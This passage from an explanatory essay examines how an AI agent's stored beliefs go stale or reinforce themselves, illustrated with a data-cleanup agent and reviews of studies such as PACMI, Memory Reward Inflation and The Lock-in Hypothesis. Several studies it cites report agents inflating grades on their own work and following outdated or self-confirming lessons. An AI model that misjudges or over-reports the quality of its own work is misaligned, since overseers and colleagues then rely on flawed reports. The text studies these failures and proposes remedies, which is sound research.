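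The researchers then isolated the effect of the outdated statement. For 74 questions, the model saw the current statement and three unrelated ones, and answered every question correctly. When they replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated one, accuracy fell to 44.6%, and every error was the outdated answer. Accuracy for the larger Qwen3-14B fell only to 87.8%.

These are small models, and the test probably exaggerates the problem. Its updates are invented, for example that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the outdated answer is often the one the model learned in training. Models don't learn in training which tables a particular company's audit reads, so outdated beliefs about a workplace should lack that reinforcement. Still, the researchers suggest an easy remedy, which is to mark replaced facts as inactive or keep them out of the context unless someone asks about the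 past.

### Following a change through its consequences

Marking one note as inactive leaves the conclusions that the agent drew from it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, bring Doyle's idea to agents' notes by storing them in a graph, with links that record which note supports another and which decisions used it. When new evidence arrives, the system works as follows:

1. A language model compares the evidence with existing notes and identifies any that it directly updates or contradicts.
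2. The system marks each updated note as superseded.
3. It follows the links outward. A claim that the old note supported now "needs verification", and a decision that used such a claim becomes "historical only".
4. It leaves every other note active, however similar its wording.
5. When someone asks about the present, it favours active notes. When someone asks about the past, it favours the old ones. If a question assumes a superseded fact, it gives the model both the old fact and the new one.

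Suppose the finance manager writes, "Since 1 March our audit has run in the new ledger, so it no longer reads rev_summary."

| Stored note | Link | New state |
|---|---|---|
| The quarterly audit reads rev_summary | Directly updated | Superseded |
| rev_summary must stay | Supported by the audit note | Needs verification |
| 60 quiet days prove little about finance's tables | Supported by the audit note | Needs verification |
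| Leave rev_summary out of the spring cleanup | Used the claim that the table must stay | Historical only |
| Finance's payroll job reads rev_staff monthly | None | Active |

The agent should now review the middle three notes. The lesson about quiet days may well still hold, since finance probably has other quarterly reports. The table may have to stay for the lawyers. If so, leaving it out of the cleanup was still right, but the system has already moved that decision into history. A safer rule for the data team would be to keep any protection in force until someone has checked it, because keeping an unneeded table for another month does little harm.

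Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each. It answered 297 of the 300 questions correctly. The best alternative, modelled on a system that links related notes, answered 271 correctly. The whole difference came from questions with a false premise, where PACMI got 97% right and the alternative got 71%. A method that had a language model rewrite notes in place correctly answered only 42% of the questions about the past, which is a good reason to keep old versions.

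The evidence for following the links is weaker. Without that step, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. Each case had only six earlier notes, and the model received up to five entries at a time, so those entries nearly always included the new evidence anyway. Removing the check for false premises had a much larger effect, raising errors on those 100 questions from 3 to 50. PACMI made 400 extra calls to a language model, compared with 100 for the alternatives that update their notes.

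PACMI's largest limitation is that the researchers supplied the dependency graph, which shows which notes support which. PACMI doesn't work out these links from the text, and no company has such a graph ready. The agent could record a link each time it draws a conclusion, which would be easier than reconstructing its reasons later. But it would record only the reasons it could identify. If it failed to link "rev_summary must stay" to the audit, that conclusion would remain active after the audit moved.

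### Expiry dates and rechecks

All these methods need some evidence that a change has happened. If nobody mentions the new ledger, the agent can only allow for the possibility that its notes have aged. Suppose a table's owner confirms that nobody uses it, and there is a chance $h$ each month that somebody starts to. After $t$ months, the probability that it is still unused is $(1-h)^t$. By the earlier rule for acting without asking, with a mistake costing $L$ and a question $c$, the agent can rely on the note as long as

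$$(1-h)^t > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If $h$ is 1% and asking a question counts as a loss of 5, the agent can rely on the confirmation for about five weeks if it wants to delete the table (a loss of 400), and for more than two years if it wants to archive it (a loss of 20). The expiry date should therefore depend on what the agent is about to do as well as on the age of the note. Nobody knows $h$ precisely, but a company could estimate it from how often past notes of each kind turned out to be wrong.

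When a note expires, the agent should only check whether it is still true. If "finance reads this table" expires and the agent then treats the table as unused and deletes it, the expiry date has caused the deletion it was meant to prevent. How often the agent uses a note is also a poor guide to whether it is still true. *ElephantBroker* (2026) measures a fact's recency from its last use, so that useful facts don't lose rank with age, and looks for stale knowledge among facts that it has never recalled. This keeps the memory tidy, but an agent can use a false note every day, and the note about the lawyers may still be true after years without use.

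Rechecking every note on a schedule takes a lot of time. If the team has 2,000 notes and a person spends three minutes on each one every quarter, the reviews take 400 hours a year. A program can do part of the work by comparing claims about use with the read log. Checking a note only when the agent is about to rely on it also saves time, but the agent has to choose well what to check.

In Nakayashiki's *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents inherited six one-line notes and could look up the sources of two before making a business decision. One note prohibited repeating a certain discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. The agents looked up that note's source about one time in five, and they followed the outdated prohibition in about three-quarters of cases. When the experimenter used one of the two lookups for that note, the number of decisions that fitted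 the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

Showing the date of the latest record beside each note barely changed what the agents checked. With a one-sentence instruction to prefer checking notes that state a limit on an action under consideration, the share of decisions that matched the current record rose by 89 percentage points. The test used a lapsed prohibition, but on the data team a lapsed permission is more dangerous, so the agent should also check any note that makes an irreversible action look safe, such as "nobody uses this table".

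Only a person can confirm some notes, such as one about what the boss wants from the cleanup. Sending the boss 50 of them at once risks approval fatigue. If the boss approves a note without reading it, its new date is worse than the old one, because the agent will trust the note for longer. It would be better to ask about a few notes after an event that could affect them, such as a reorganisation, a new system or the departure of the person who supplied them. For example, when finance moved to the new ledger, someone on the project could have sent the data team a list of the tables that the old audit used.

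## How a wrong belief can produce its own support

An agent can hold a belief that was wrong from the start and keep finding evidence for it, because its own actions affect what evidence it sees. On the data team, this could happen if the agent avoids an option it wrongly thinks is bad, takes silence for approval, or learns from records of its own mistakes. It could also happen if colleagues change their behaviour to fit what the agent expects.

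### Options the agent never tries again

Suppose the agent needs approval before each archiving job. It usually emails the table's owner, who answers in time for 60% of requests. The company then introduces a form that goes to the owner's whole team and gets an answer in time for 80% of requests. The agent tries the form once and gets no answer.

If the agent began by treating every success rate as equally likely, its estimate after $s$ successes in $n$ attempts is

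$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

After one failure, the agent estimates the form's success rate at 1/3. That is below email's 60%, so it goes back to email for good. The agent applied Bayes' rule correctly to one observation, but it collects no more observations of the form, so the estimate never changes. One agent in five would start with this failure and then miss 20 approvals in every 100 requests.

The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the form worked only 40% of the time but succeeded at first, the agent would keep using it, and the failures would bring its estimate down. An agent that always picks what looks best will therefore tend to be too pessimistic about the options it avoids. One retry of the form wouldn't fix this, since a success would raise the agent's estimate only to 1/2. The form would need three successes in a row for its estimate to overtake email's.

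A language-model agent can make a wrong belief harder to correct by storing the conclusion without the number of observations behind it. *Belief Memory* gives the example of a note that reads "API X failed", which gives a later agent no reason to try again. The paper proposes storing rival explanations with probabilities, none above 99%, and showing the agent all of them whenever it looks one up. When the researchers planted false conclusions in the memory of agents doing simulated household tasks, an agent using this method corrected nearly twice as many as one that stored single conclusions. But the method keeps only explanations that some observation has already supported, so an explanation that never occurred to the agent still goes untested.

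### Silence taken as approval

Suppose the agent archives a table when it is 90% sure that nobody uses it, and hears nothing for a month. What it should conclude depends on how likely a month of silence would be if somebody did need the table. For a table that one quarterly report reads, that probability is about 2/3, so

$$P(\text{unused} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{2}{3}} = 0.93$$

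An agent that expects people to complain quickly might put the probability of silence at 10%, and the same calculation would then give 99%.

With the payoffs used earlier, an agent should delete a table without asking only if it is more than 98.75% sure. The second agent has just passed that threshold because it guessed wrong about how soon people complain. If it had archived 100 such tables, about 97 would have drawn no complaint after a month. Of those 97, the agent would expect one to be in use, but about seven would be.

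People who need an archived table may stay silent for many reasons. They may be on leave or not know whom to tell. An analyst may have rebuilt the table from another source and so never complain, even though archiving it created a day's work. If only the lawyers need the table, and only when a customer sues, a month without complaints should barely change the agent's confidence.

The agent can make silence more informative. It can log failed attempts to read the archived table, so that finding a mistake doesn't depend on somebody complaining. It can also wait 90 days instead of 30, so that a quarterly report will have run. It would also help to look at how long people took to notice past mistakes.

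### Learning from its own mistakes

If the agent now stores "archived this table, no problems", it may use that record as an example the next time it sees a similar table. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this in three agents: one that wrote code to answer questions about health records, one that planned a car's path, and one that identified attacks on a network. Before each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks with their solutions. The more a new task resembled an old one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, whether or not the old output was right.

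The researchers compared four rules for what to store. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each agent succeeded.

| What the memory contained | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every solution the agent produced | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Solutions that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Solutions checked against the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

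Storing everything was worse than learning nothing new, and clearly worse for two of the agents. To test whether errors in the stored solutions were responsible, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples with the correct paths filled in. The agent did better with the corrected examples, and when it had stored everything, its advantage over the uncorrected version grew as it completed more tasks. Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and the best rule relied on an answer key that a data team doesn't have.

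Agents also store general lessons, and a lesson drawn from a mistake can lead the agent to keep repeating it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent whose task forbids paying for a reservation change with travel certificates. The payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps, and it stores the advice to reorder them and try again. The paper uses the term "self-confirmation trap" for a stored lesson that reinforces the error it came from.

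Deleting the bad lesson may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that the agent can infer the same lesson again from records of what it did while following it. In most of the settings they examined, lessons descended from a harmful-looking lesson were more often harmful themselves. This is weak evidence that one bad lesson leads to another, because hard tasks could produce both. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own memory can also copy a false claim from one version to the next, a problem that *KEEPER* calls self-consistency bias.

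Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, simulated an agent that answers questions from a store of notes, adds each answer to the store and never deletes anything. After they planted false notes, most stores ended up either mostly true or mostly false, because the more false notes the agent retrieved, the more likely it was to write another. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the store ended up mostly false in all 20 runs. However, the agent retrieved notes at random, and ranking them by similarity instead changed the share of runs that ended badly by 50 percentage points. The simulation shows that a store can become mostly true or mostly false from the same start, but not how often this happens in real workplaces.

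### Beliefs that shift without new evidence

A long session can change an agent's beliefs even if the agent stores nothing. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked a model a question, had it do something that filled its context, and asked again. In one set of tests, two models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions. In another, a model read long texts by political writers and figures, or researched them on the web, and then answered survey questions on politics. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side. The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, followed by the percentage of actions.

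| Model | After a debate | After reading | After web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |

The debate column is not directly comparable with the other two because it covers different questions. Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation, since a model can give different answers to the same question. But reading usually moved the models' stated beliefs towards the politics of the text. Hiding the sentences most relevant to a question had no consistent effect on two models tested, which suggests that the general slant of the text mattered more than particular facts in it.

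Changing one's mind after a good argument is reasonable, and these tests don't show which changes were improvements. Workplace agents raise a concern because much of their context is their own earlier writing. An agent that has spent a day describing tables as clutter might judge the next table more harshly, though Geng and colleagues did not test models on their own work.

A simple property of Bayesian reasoning offers a way to detect some of these shifts. An agent should not be able to predict which way its next piece of evidence will move it, because if it could, it should have moved already. When the data-team agent was 75% sure that a table was unused, it had a five-in-six chance of finding no reads in the log, which would take it to 90%, and a one-in-six chance of finding a read, which would take it to zero. The average of those two results is $\tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.90 = 0.75$, exactly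 where it started. In general, if $b$ is a belief and $\Delta b$ the later change in it,

$$E[\Delta b \mid b] = 0$$

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for it by fitting a line to many pairs of earlier beliefs and later changes:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \varepsilon$$

The slope $\beta_1$, called the Martingale Score, should be close to zero. A score of 0.1 means that if one belief starts 50 percentage points above another, it will on average rise by five points more, so high beliefs tend to drift up and low ones down. The test needs no answer key, so it suits hard-to-check beliefs about an organisation.

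He and colleagues had six models reason step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o judged each model's confidence from its text. Scores were positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. For a single step of reasoning, they averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference overall (0.072, compared with 0.075 without a prompt).

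A positive score shows that the earlier belief, the later one or both are flawed. A model that starts out too cautious and becomes justifiably confident through reasoning would also get a positive score. But forecasts were less accurate in the set-ups with scores further from zero, which counts against that explanation. The same link did not appear for the papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are a noisy standard of truth. The models are now old, and the study covers only reasoning about information already in hand, not the search for new evidence.

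A company could run the test on its own agent by logging the agent's confidence before and after each review of a table. But the score can't detect an option that the agent never tries again. If the estimate for that option stays at 1/3, there are no changes in which to find a slope.

### People who adapt to the agent

So far, the agent's beliefs have not affected its colleagues' behaviour. That could change if the agent publishes its estimates in the data catalogue. Analysts who see "probably unused" next to a table may choose another one, and the log would then show few or no reads of the first table.

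In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for cases in which acting on a prediction changes the predicted outcome. A well-known example from economics is the Black-Scholes-Merton model of option prices. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts that sociologists found traders who used the model brought prices closer to the model's predictions.

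For the catalogue, suppose that if the agent labels a group of tables with a probability $p$ of being unused, the share that nobody reads the next month is

$$g(p) = 0.45 + 0.5\,p$$

If the agent starts with a label of 50%, it finds that 70% of the tables go unread. It raises the label to 70% and finds 80%, then 85%, and so on. The label settles at 90% because $g(0.9) = 0.9$, a fixed point that Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable. The agent is now perfectly calibrated, and its label matches each new month of logs. Yet if the label had been zero, people would have used 55% of the same tables.

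Good calibration on these logs is therefore weak evidence that the labels help. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the stronger point that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it shapes and still have the largest possible expected error on them. The shift may be harmless if analysts move to better tables, or harmful if finance starts keeping private copies in spreadsheets.

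*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats publishing a prediction as an intervention with its own causal effect. The data team could measure this effect by leaving the label off some tables chosen at random and comparing how much people use the labelled and unlabelled ones. If 90% of the labelled tables go unread but only half of the unlabelled ones do, the labels are causing much of the disuse.

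People can also adopt the agent's beliefs and then report them back. Suppose a finance manager starts with no view, sees some evidence, and thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that a table is unused. The manager tells the agent, which stores 75%. A month later the manager has forgotten the conversation, asks the agent, hears "75%" and takes it for a second opinion. The manager's odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%, although nobody has learned anything new. If the agent then records 90%, the next round will start from that figure.

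Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, build a mathematical model of this double counting. One AI system and $N-1$ people try to estimate the same quantity. Each person keeps making independent, noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, which the AI in turn builds from what the people tell it. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's a weight $\lambda_2$, where 1 means full trust. The outcome depends on whether

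$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

At or below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth, but above it the group settles on a false value and becomes ever more confident in it. Real measurements add to people's confidence at a steady rate, while double counting makes it grow exponentially, so new measurements eventually hardly matter. With an agent and nine colleagues, weights of just over one third are enough to cause this. The result assumes that nobody ever notices the double counting and that people talk only to the agent, so they never check facts together.

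Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, each holding an opinion on a topic from a debating forum. Another copy read all their opinions and sent back a summary, and the researchers told the 100 to treat it as an authority. Over 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics converged near one extreme or the other. The simulation included no new evidence, so the result shows what this kind of feedback can do when nothing opposes it.

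The data from real users are mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over a year, and measured the diversity of ideas in people's messages. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, diversity turned downward at each of the three version changes they had the data to test. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures trended down after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Other events around the same dates could have contributed, and less varied messages don't necessarily mean false beliefs. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

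### Ways to break the loop

The most direct remedy for an untested belief is to test it on purpose. Unlike curiosity in general, such a test concerns an option that the agent would otherwise use. One common rule gives each option a score, its average success so far plus a bonus for having had few trials:

$$\text{score} = \bar r + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average, $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried this option, $N$ is the total number of attempts across all options, and $c$ sets how much the agent explores. With $c = 0.5$, and email succeeding 60% of the time, the agent would try the form again on its 16th request. If that failed too, it would wait until about the 70th. Wang and colleagues use a version of this rule to let an agent choose how to draw on its past records. On two benchmarks, the agent did better with this rule than with any fixed choice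 or with random choice, though that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus. The agent should also test a belief only when a failure would do little harm, so it can retry a form, but it shouldn't delete a table to find out whether anyone needs it.

Evidence from outside the agent helps only if it doesn't share the agent's errors. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), agents graded their own past work and later trusted wrong solutions because they had graded them too highly. The researchers prove that a second judge can correct such grades only if its verdicts depend on whether the work is actually correct and its mistakes are not linked to the agent's own. In their tests, the mistakes of stronger models, models from other companies and panels of models were all too closely linked to the agent's. Their method for lowering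 inflated grades without an answer key raised accuracy on database queries to 56.9%, compared with 54.0% for an agent that trusted its own grades and 52.4% for one with no memory. Inflated grades therefore reduced the benefit of memory on this task but did not eliminate it.

On the data team, finance's own schedule of reports is better evidence than a second agent reading the same log, which will probably miss the same things. Relying on a poor judge can make an agent less accurate. When Xiong and colleagues let the language-model judge decide which old records to delete as unhelpful, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, whereas deletion based on the right answers raised it from 63.3% to 67.7%. Checking early also helps. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the timing of a fixed number of verified notes mattered more than their share of the store, because the first few steps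 largely determined the outcome.

Another precaution is to mark a note as the agent's own inference, which is part of recording its provenance. Chen and colleagues found that such marks changed the outcome only when the marked notes were less reliable. They also found that admitting a new note only if it agreed with the existing ones made things worse when most of those were false, because the false notes agreed with one another. A mark is therefore most useful if it triggers a rule, for example that the agent's own inferences, however many, cannot justify a deletion.

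Wang and colleagues go further. Their agent keeps the raw records of what it did and what happened, infers any advice it needs for the current task, and discards that advice afterwards. Across three open-weight models and three benchmarks, it succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents that stored only raw records and 49.0% for agents that stored only lessons. In a direct comparison, storing the advice instead of discarding it cut one model's success on household tasks from 54.7% to 26.7%, but a stronger model's only from 96.0% to 92.7%. But the agent also discards good advice. In a small test with 30 everyday tasks in simulated apps, correct written advice raised success from 23% to 40% and incorrect advice lowered it to 20%, so a lesson that a person has confirmed is probably worth keeping.

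The agent can avoid double counting between itself and people by asking what they know before telling them what it thinks. A table's owner will answer "What do you use this table for?" from their own knowledge, but may answer "I'm 90% sure nobody uses this. Do you agree?" by repeating the agent's opinion. This argument follows from Qiu and colleagues' model, but they did not test the practice. It also conflicts with the earlier advice that an agent should include its findings when it asks for approval. The agent can do both by asking the open question and recording the reply before it shows the owner the log and asks for permission to delete the table. Because this takes two messages instead of one, it makes sense mainly for irreversible actions.
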